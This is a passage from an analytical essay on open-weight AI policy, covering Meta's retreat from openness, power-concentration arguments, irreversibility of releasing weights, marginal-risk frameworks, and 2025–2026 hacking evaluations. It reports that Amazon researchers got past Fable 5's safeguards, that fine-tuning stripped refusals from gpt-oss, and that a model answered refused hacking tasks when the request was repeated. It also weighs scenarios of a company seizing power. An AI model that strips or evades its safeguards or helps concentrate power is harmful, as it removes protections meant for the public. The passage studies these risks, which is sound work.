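Zuckerberg still gives much the same moral reasons as before. He wants to spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies, but his plan for doing so has changed. In 2024 he called open source necessary for a good future, and it was his main way of giving people power. In 2026 he expects people to get that power mostly from a personal agent that Meta runs for them, with open models as a helpful addition.

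A free agent can help people, but users of Meta's agent depend on Meta much as Meta depended on Apple. Meta can change the agent's rules, raise its price or refuse a customer. The 2024 letter presented open source as the solution to that kind of dependence, so anyone convinced by the letter should find the new plan less satisfactory.

The fully private mode promised in the essay, in which even Meta can't see what people ask their agents, would address part of this concern. It would also weaken the safety case for keeping models closed, which relies partly on providers noticing dangerous customers.

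### Two readings of the record

On a charitable reading, Meta never promised to publish everything. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, three months before the letter, that he had not committed to releasing every model. Meta would withhold a model, he said, if some qualitative change in its abilities made publishing it irresponsible. The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, already barred the release of a model above a certain risk level until safeguards reduced the risk. On this view, openness always depended on whether a model was safe to publish and whether Meta could publish it without losing too much. Llama 3.1 met both conditions and Muse Wonder might meet neither, so Meta could sincerely support openness and still withhold Muse Wonder.

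This reading explains most of the record, and Meta deserves some credit for publishing several strong models it could have kept. The main weakness is Zuckerberg's letter. He mentioned testing models for dangers before release, but he did not tell developers that Meta might stop publishing its best models once it could sell them. He said that openness served Meta's interests and would therefore last. If openness always depended on what it cost Meta, he should have told developers who were deciding whether to build on Llama.

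On a critical reading, Meta gave its models away while it was not trying to sell them. Free models made it harder for OpenAI and others to charge high prices, and attracted developers to Meta's tools. Once Meta wanted paying customers of its own, it closed its best model but continued to describe openness in moral terms. It began publishing weights again when American companies were turning to Chinese models, and chose models that were small or no longer its best.

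Meta seems to keep closed the models it most wants to sell. That would explain why it closed every new flagship in 2026, and why large hosting companies need a deal with Meta before they can sell access to Muse Spark Open. Even so, Meta gave up some possible revenue by publishing that model, since many customers can now run it without paying Meta. A simpler version of this criticism, that Meta opens its models when it is behind and closes them when it is ahead, does not fit the facts. Meta published Llama 3.1 when that model was close to the best in the world, and kept Muse Spark closed although it was behind its rivals.

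The commercial explanation seems better overall, because Meta's business reasons changed at about the same time as its conduct, while its moral reasons hardly changed. But safety may well have been a real reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, alongside commercial ones.

### Why motive does not settle the argument

Some critics dismiss what Meta says because of its self-interest. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI Model* insulted Zuckerberg's intellect and concluded that Meta must be pivoting to stay relevant because its AI strategy wasn't working. Even if this is true, it does not show that any claim in Meta's essay is false. Smoke alarm makers profit from the belief that smoke alarms save lives, and that belief is true. Whether open models prevent a concentration of power depends on how people would use them and what the alternatives are,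 not on what Meta earns.

The same rule applies to Meta's opponents. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that some models are too dangerous to publish, and they earn money by selling access to models they don't publish. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg linked closed companies' lobbying against open source to their revenue. A financial motive isn't enough to refute their safety arguments or his own.

A company's motives matter more when people can't easily check its claims. Anyone can examine the argument that widely shared AI keeps power in balance, but outsiders can't easily check whether Muse Spark Open was safe enough to publish without seeing the full evaluation. Meta wanted to release the model, so it is reasonable to give its own assessment less weight than an independent one.

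A company's motives also help to predict what it will do. In 2024, Meta's business reasons made its commitment to openness more believable, because people could see what it stood to gain. Those reasons have since weakened, so a developer planning a product for the next five years should not assume that Meta's next good model will be downloadable. The models Meta has already published are a safer basis, because the developer can keep a copy whatever Meta decides later.

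## The argument that openness prevents concentration of power

The main moral argument that Zuckerberg makes for openness is older than Llama. In 2015, when Elon Musk was helping to found OpenAI, he said the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have far more power than everyone else. People have since made the argument in several forms, most of which share these steps:

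1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. If developers keep their models closed, a few companies and governments will control that power.
3. People who hold so much power tend to abuse it.
4. Publishing the weights spreads the power among many people.
5. When many people have similar power, they keep one another in check.
6. So developers should publish the weights.

### Three versions of the argument

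In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more money and skill than the other. In business, he argues, a single company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic and more people would share in its growth. He also thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so he wants many agents that work for different people and check one another.

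Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, said in a 2026 speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week that he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He worries that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, those companies' biases will shape what everyone learns, since "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He compares this with the press, where readers need many newspapers because none is neutral. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, so he wants them to adapt open ones to their own languages and values.

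Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 and signed by technology companies, argues that open weights let many organisations compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. This competition, it says, stops the gains from ending up "concentrated in a few hands". The letter also argues that open weights let customers avoid depending on one supplier, and that if everyone relied on a small number of closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

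These versions rest on different assumptions, so one can be wrong without the others being wrong. Zuckerberg's depends on superintelligence arriving soon. LeCun doesn't expect human-level AI within two or three years, and his version requires only that people get their information from AI. The companies' version would apply to any important technology that a few suppliers controlled.

### Access to a model and control over it

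Even some of Zuckerberg's critics accept that concentrated AI power would be dangerous. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, rejects most of Zuckerberg's essay but calls that concentration terrifying. It is less obvious that closed models must lead to it.

A company can keep its weights private and still let everyone use the model. It could offer a superintelligent lawyer as a free service, and Meta plans to offer its personal agents to billions of people this way. The lawyer and business examples are therefore arguments for wide access, but not for publishing weights unless access to somebody else's service is inadequate.

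Equal access to an AI system may not prevent concentration of power, because the provider remains more powerful than its customers. For example, if two neighbours in a dispute both use a lawyer provided by Meta, neither has an advantage over the other, but both might want a different lawyer to sue Meta. Shimabukuro (2026) reports this objection from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralised AI. Goertzel argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. Tech Policy Press published a similar criticism of Zuckerberg's plan for billions of personal agents that all depend on a few companies' infrastructure.

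As long as several companies offer good closed models, they could find one. Zuckerberg himself says that several leading labs whose models have different values could check one another. So Premise 2 is fairly weak while strong closed providers compete. It becomes much stronger if one of them gets far ahead, or if one government can give orders to them all.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, to find and fix security flaws. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to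 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* described the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in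 more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

This is good evidence that people can lose a closed model overnight. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and neither those users nor the company could do anything about the order that evening. The order would not have affected someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Within a week, at a trade fair in Paris, LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press and called American models' closed source a fundamental flaw, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The Chinese company Zhipu AI launched a competing model, GLM-5.2, the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models.

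In this episode, a government used its power over Anthropic, whereas advocates of openness usually describe a company abusing its power over its customers. In one respect this strengthens the case for open weights, because competition between closed providers offers little protection if they all answer to the same authorities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

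On the other hand, the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. Open-weight models would not have been an equally good replacement, since the best ones were months behind. The speed of the shutdown will also partly reassure anyone who wants governments to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed that the government should have this power, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. No such process existed, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the regulatory environment as ad hoc.

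### Does publishing weights spread power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness spreads power much less than advocates claim. *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* examines data, human labour, software tools, computing power and other things AI depends on, and finds that large companies control most of them even when a model is open. Someone who downloads a model still needs chips, which mostly come from Nvidia, and serving many users usually requires a cloud company's data centre. Free software tools can also strengthen the company that made them. Many researchers build models with PyTorch, which Meta created, so their work fits easily into Meta's own systems. Widder and colleagues accept that people can inspect, reuse and extend open models, but they deny that openness alone brings democratic control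 or real competition.

The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all signed the July letter, as did Nvidia. All four can earn money from open models, whoever trains them. This suggests that the companies with the most computing power don't see open weights as much of a threat to that advantage, though it doesn't refute the letter.

The lawyer example shows why computing power matters. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit download the same superintelligent lawyer. One can afford to run only a single copy, while the other rents enough computers to run ten thousand, which read every document and rehearse every argument the opponent might make. Publishing the weights leaves the poorer company much better off than if only its opponent had the lawyer, but it doesn't make the two sides equal. Zuckerberg's plan has the same problem, because Meta intends to auction extra computing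 capacity to users.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data, so influence over the future will depend more on existing wealth and political power. He did not think this was entirely bad, because many countries and companies own computers and governments can regulate those computers to some extent, whereas a secret breakthrough could put one laboratory far ahead of everyone else. But he also described a case in which openness would help a small group take over. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a few people who have that idea could combine it with everyone else's published work.

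Download figures are mixed evidence that open models have spread power. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. It warns that when developers don't share their data and code, their design choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models. This is a problem for LeCun's version of the argument, which calls for many assistants with different outlooks. If most of them start from the same few models, they may share the same blind spots, unlike newspapers that each send out their own reporters.

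Still, the developer of a popular open model has much less power over its users than the developer of a popular closed one. It can't raise the price of copies that people already have, or switch them off.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 and found that the market for open models had become less concentrated. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Developers outside the top twenty later increased their share from 20% to more than half, even when the researchers credited downloads of adapted models to the developers of the originals. The researchers also found signs of a new concentration around two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen.

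Longpre and colleagues warn that raw download counts exaggerate the popularity of older models, because automated software keeps downloading models that nobody is using. The OSI's figure may partly reflect this. Neither set of figures compares open developers with closed companies, and both count a hobbyist's image generator the same as a leading language model.

Publishing a model spreads less power if its developer keeps a better one. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, and Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month lead matters a great deal. By his reasoning, people who rely on open weights are at a serious disadvantage against companies that have the newest closed models, including Meta, which has Muse Wonder.

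Zuckerberg also concedes that AI systems able to improve themselves could upset the balance. If one lab's system learned to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity, and no other lab's could, that lab would need only 1% of the world's computing capacity to slightly outweigh all the others combined (the equivalent of 100 units against 99). He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on how a few companies chose to use their data centres, and the public would have to trust them to keep their promises. Publishing weights would contribute little to that balance.

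### Does spread power check itself?

A brilliant lawyer is less of an advantage in a lawsuit if the other side has one too. The same is true to some extent of competition between businesses or political parties, but not of every kind of power. If someone releases an engineered virus, the victims need a vaccine in time, and being able to release a virus of their own doesn't help them.

Newton worries most that the essay treats AI safety as a matter of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems they build. He also complains that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would deal with a harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. In 2017, Bostrom gave a similar example of a microorganism that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against. The more independent groups can make it, the harder it is to prevent its release,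 whether by accident, in a war, or by someone who wants to destroy the world.

To deal with the threat of biological attacks, Zuckerberg would restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials, speed up the development of cures, and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. He also points out that the police and the armed forces have more computing power than criminals and can therefore get more out of the same models. These are sensible points, but the last relies on governments being much stronger than the people they police, while elsewhere in the essay he wants individuals to be strong enough to keep governments in check. He would also let the government see new models while companies are still training them, and perhaps use advanced systems before the public can. This may help against terrorists, but it makes ordinary people weaker relative to the state.

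Open weights don't necessarily favour citizens over governments. A dictatorship can download the same model as its dissidents, and it also has the police, surveillance records and more computing power. Dissidents may still gain a lot from an assistant that the government can't monitor. Whether they gain more than the government does probably depends on the country.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how a large number of mostly harmless people can still be dangerous. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a million people hold a model that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so over the next ten years. The chance that any given person does not is 0.999999. If people act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one catastrophe is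 therefore about 63%:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

This result assumes that nobody can stop an attempt. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the chance would fall to about 1%.

It also assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't, because everyone has the same model and it either can help cause a catastrophe or can't. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that it can, and that if it can, each holder has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no one could succeed.

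The alternative might be a single company that holds the model alone and has, say, a 5% chance of using it to seize power.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| A million independent holders, no defence | 63% |
| A million independent holders, defenders stop 99 of 100 attempts | 1% |
| A million holders, with a 90% chance that the model can't help any of them | 10% |
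| One holder with a 5% chance of seizing power | 5% |

With these numbers, the single holder is much safer than a million undefended ones but more dangerous than a million holders facing excellent defences. Nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes can reverse the ranking. If each of the million people had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, spreading the model would carry a risk of about 1% even without defences. The conclusion would also change if a company with superintelligence had a 50% chance of abusing it.

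The disasters also differ in how well people could respond to them. After most attacks by one person, everyone else can still respond, though a bad enough pandemic could leave few people to do so. A company or government that had seized power could stop anyone from removing it, perhaps permanently.

There are also options between one holder and a million. Five companies might each have a strong interest in stopping any of the others from taking over, and a catastrophe that killed their customers would be bad for all of them. The idea that rivals check each other's power seems most plausible when there are a few large ones. That supports having several leading developers, but it doesn't show that they should all publish their weights.

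### More developers and less time

Bostrom expected openness to increase the number of leading developers, and he thought this would make AI itself harder to control. Suppose a developer has finished an extremely capable system but needs six months to make it safe. It can wait if its nearest competitor is two years behind, but if twenty competitors are right behind it, waiting may only let a less careful one deploy first. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them would wait would be 73% with three developers but only 12% with twenty. A developer in a close race would also struggle to justify a safety measure that made its AI much slower.

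Zuckerberg replied that many AI systems would hold one another in check. Bostrom had considered this argument nine years earlier and objected that the systems could compete without protecting people. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. AI systems built from the same published code might also share a flaw, so they could all fail together. Zuckerberg wants labs to build models with different values, but open weights may work against this if everyone adapts the same few models.

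Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and research ideas as soon as possible. A company that publishes only weights reveals less about how to build the next model, so it probably speeds up the race less than his analysis suggests. But the company still gives competitors a strong model to study and build on.

Bostrom's overall view was tentative. He thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which he found attractive. But he also expected it to make the race to develop AI closer, which would make coordination between countries harder and take away a leading developer's chance to slow down. He judged these effects to be negative on balance if the main concern is preventing human extinction.

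He also considered a compromise in which a developer keeps its systems open while they are weak and closes them when they become dangerous. This might bring the early benefits of openness without the later risks, but it would weaken the argument about power. If a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the AI that matters most. Meta's decision to close its best models in 2026 illustrates the problem, whatever its reasons.

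### Other ways to limit concentrated power

Governments could use antitrust law to block mergers between leading developers, or to stop a cloud company from giving its own models better terms than a competitor's. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and for the labs to switch cloud providers. Antitrust law can address the bottleneck that Widder and colleagues identified, which open weights do little to relieve. However, cases often take years, and breaking up a leading developer could create the close race that Bostrom feared.

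Public computing capacity would help people who have ideas but can't afford a data centre. The companies behind the July letter asked for wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and tools. The United States began a small pilot of public computing, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. LeCun is promoting Project Tapestry, a version that doesn't depend on one government. Countries, universities and companies train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only its parameters, so nobody has to hand over their data. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan and Vietnam. LeCun thinks the shared model could outperform closed ones, which seems optimistic when Meta alone has committed roughly $100 billion or more to its new models. But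 even a somewhat weaker public model would give people an alternative if a company cut them off.

With regulated access, developers would keep the weights, and the law would set out who could use a model and when a provider could refuse them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a related system in which a risk assessment determines how open each model should be. Anthropic already restricts Mythos 5 to approved organisations, but in that case a private company decides who gets access. A law could require providers to serve customers on equal terms, give notice before withdrawing a model, and explain their reasons to a court. Such a law would address much of what went wrong in June, when people lost access without warning or a detailed explanation.

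Regulated access seems the best of these options for a model that could help one person kill thousands, because it lets many people benefit without giving every user a permanent copy. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide who gets access. In June, the US government chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, while everyone else waited. Courts and clear laws can restrain a government that respects them, but people would be safer from one that doesn't if they had a copy of the weights on a computer it couldn't reach.

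## The argument that releasing weights is an irreversible risk

A copy of the weights on a private computer protects its owner from a hostile government or a provider that withdraws its service. For the same reason, nobody can take the copy back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, concluded that developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They used "open-source" loosely to mean making weights public. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

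1. Some AI models can help people cause grave harm, or soon will.
2. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model.
4. A developer can't undo a release.
5. Developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.
6. So above some level of capability, developers should withhold the weights until publishing them is safe enough.

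The conclusion covers only the most capable models. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the worst dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They also expected some withheld models to become safe to publish later, as safeguards and society's defences improved. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but warned that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

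Hardly anyone disputes Premises 2, 3 and 4. Even the companies behind Microsoft's July letter, which opposed restrictions on open weights, conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments, said there was "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of published copies (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). The 2026 edition says that open-weight models bring benefits for research and business, especially to people with few resources, but that nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them where no one is watching.

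Irreversibility also makes honest mistakes harder to fix. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Testing before release is also less informative, because a model that behaves well in the developer's tests may behave differently after someone else fine-tunes it.

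Premise 5 is weaker. Seger and colleagues suggest staged releases and special access for researchers and auditors, which would preserve much of the value of openness for science. But neither makes people independent of the provider, which is the main reason many users want the weights. Most of the disagreement, though, is about Premise 1 and how to tell when a model is too capable to publish.

### Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons

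Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. He has said in interviews that the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material. For a powerful AI model, the main obstacle is the cost of training, which others no longer have to pay once a developer publishes the weights.

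The comparison with uranium holds for cost, because a group that could never afford to train a leading model can afford to fine-tune one. It understates the problem in one respect, since guards can count and lock up uranium, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies.

The analogy between AI models and nuclear weapons fails because people use them for different purposes. A nuclear weapon has practically no peaceful use, while nearly everyone who downloads a model wants it for something harmless or valuable. A bomb is also a finished weapon, whereas someone who gets advice from a model on making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. This second difference is smaller for cyberattacks, since a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

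Radioactive material in general might be a better comparison. Governments let hospitals use medical isotopes but guard weapons-grade uranium, which is close to what Seger and colleagues propose for AI. But nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is nearly as well as a physicist can measure how enriched uranium is.

### The value of waiting

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but release can't be undone. If the developer is unsure whether the model is dangerous, this is a reason to wait, even when release would probably turn out well.

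Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a harmless model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for three years, after which the model would be obsolete. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 200 units of net harm. The expected value of publishing now is:

0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7

If the developer instead spends a year on tests that reliably show whether the model is dangerous, it can publish only if the answer is no. It loses the first year's benefits but avoids the harm:

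0.9 × 20 = 18

Waiting is much better, although publishing now also has a positive expected value. If the chance of danger were only 2%, publishing now would be worth about 25 units and waiting about 20, so the developer should publish. With these numbers, the two choices are about equal when the chance of danger is 5%.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is useful only if the developer tests the model or others improve their defences in the meantime. Otherwise, the public loses the benefits of open weights during the delay and gains nothing in return.

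OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early case. In February, OpenAI announced a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI worked on detecting machine-written text. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

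The false alarm over GPT-2 doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to delay releasing the full-sized model. OpenAI couldn't have known in February 2019 whether the model would be dangerous, and the delay lasted only nine months. People often cite GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards, as proof that warnings about open weights are exaggerated, but the episode is better evidence that one developer's caution can achieve little. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, more than two months before OpenAI published the original.

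A recent delay was much shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model for Z.ai during the delay, and that Z.ai then published it under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough for the world's software companies to repair the flaws such a model can find.

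### What waiting costs

While a developer delays releasing a model's weights, a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company has to use an older model, and researchers can't study the new model's internal workings. These losses are also irreversible, because the time can't be recovered, but they are usually much smaller than the disaster the developer hopes to avoid.

A model also loses value quickly. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three months on general tests, so a model that a developer holds back for eighteen months may hardly be worth releasing. The developer can sell access in the meantime, which gives it a reason to keep finding more to test, and the delay can easily become permanent.

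The other main reply is that somebody else will publish an equally capable model anyway. If a competitor will do so next month, withholding a model prevents at most a month of misuse. This is a serious reply now that several Chinese companies publish strong models, but it works only for a developer whose model is no better than the open models others are about to release.

Even a short delay can help defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can use them to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards, so a release that narrows the gap gives defenders less time.

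The companies behind the July letter added that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them. This is true, and if a thief publishes stolen weights, the release is as permanent as if the developer had published them. Keeping a model closed therefore preserves the option to wait only if the company can protect the weights. Still, publishing the weights makes it almost certain that the wrong people will get them, which is otherwise only a possibility.

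### Marginal risk

These replies concern a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the danger people would face without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess this risk. Its 25 authors include Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, and Joelle Pineau of Meta, though they did not write on behalf of their employers.

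The framework has six steps. The table applies them to an imaginary case.

| Step | What to establish | Example (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Criminals with little skill use a new open-weight model to break into small companies' networks |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year |
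| 3. Existing defences | How well people already prevent it | Companies stop 90% of attempts, so 1,000 succeed |
| 4. Marginal risk | What the open model adds | Attempts rise to 15,000 and companies stop only 88%, so 1,800 succeed, an increase of 800 |
| 5. Ease of defence | How far people could adapt | Companies use the same model to find their own weaknesses and stop 91%, so 1,350 succeed, an increase of 350 |
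| 6. Uncertainty | What the analysis takes for granted | If companies are slow to adapt, the increase stays near 800 |

The size of the risk depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Suppose criminals could misuse other models instead, so that 1,200 break-ins would succeed even if the developer withheld this one. Releasing it would then add only 150 break-ins once companies have adapted, rather than 350. Two analysts could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about the size of the risk if one compares the release with a world without open models and the other with a world that already has several.

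Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They found a considerable risk from image generators used to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Image editing software already allowed this, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, could run on an ordinary laptop, and had already harmed people. The researchers found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could also use the models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully for this purpose. The second finding depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which looks much less safe after the advances of 2026.

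The paper also examined seven published analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. This is a fair criticism of people who treated the dangers as proven, but the paper notes that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. People still disagree about what to do when the evidence is missing. If a release were easy to reverse, a developer could reasonably publish the model and watch for harm. Because it isn't, Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks rigorously first, including how others might modify the model.

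Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't determine whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The first question is about absolute risk and the second is about marginal risk.

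*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it could do after someone had altered it. OpenAI instead built altered versions itself, imagining an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It made a version that almost never refused, then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

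The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level, by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

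The hacking version barely improved after OpenAI trained it on 264 security puzzles, and its gains on harder ones were within the margin of error. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools rather than a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the larger model did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible. They did not give the competing open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they had limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model.

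The company that ran most of these tests had an interest in publishing, but it asked the right question and published enough detail for others to criticise its answer. The reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. Each developer may show that its model adds little to what is already available, while a series of such releases gradually makes dangerous abilities available to everyone. In another invented example, suppose each new model raises the total risk by 5%. After twelve releases the risk is about 80% higher, though each developer could truthfully say it added only 5%.

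Each release becomes part of the existing risk against which the next developer measures its own model, so the baseline keeps shifting. The argument that others will publish anyway makes this problem worse, because every developer can use it.

A developer can avoid this by comparing its model with a fixed standard. Meta's framework does so, at least on paper, by comparing a model with a world without general-purpose AI. OpenAI's High level is also a fixed threshold.

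But a fixed threshold doesn't make the marginal argument false. If ten equally dangerous models are already public, withholding an eleventh prevents very little harm. Fixed thresholds work best if every leading developer observes them, and one company can't arrange that alone. The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights was partly about whether governments should require all of them to do so.

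### Tests of hacking ability in 2026

Open-weight models improved quickly at hacking in the year after OpenAI's tests. UK AISI gave leading models 70 short security tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the best open-weight model it had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

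Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it answered when the request was repeated. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with an open model.

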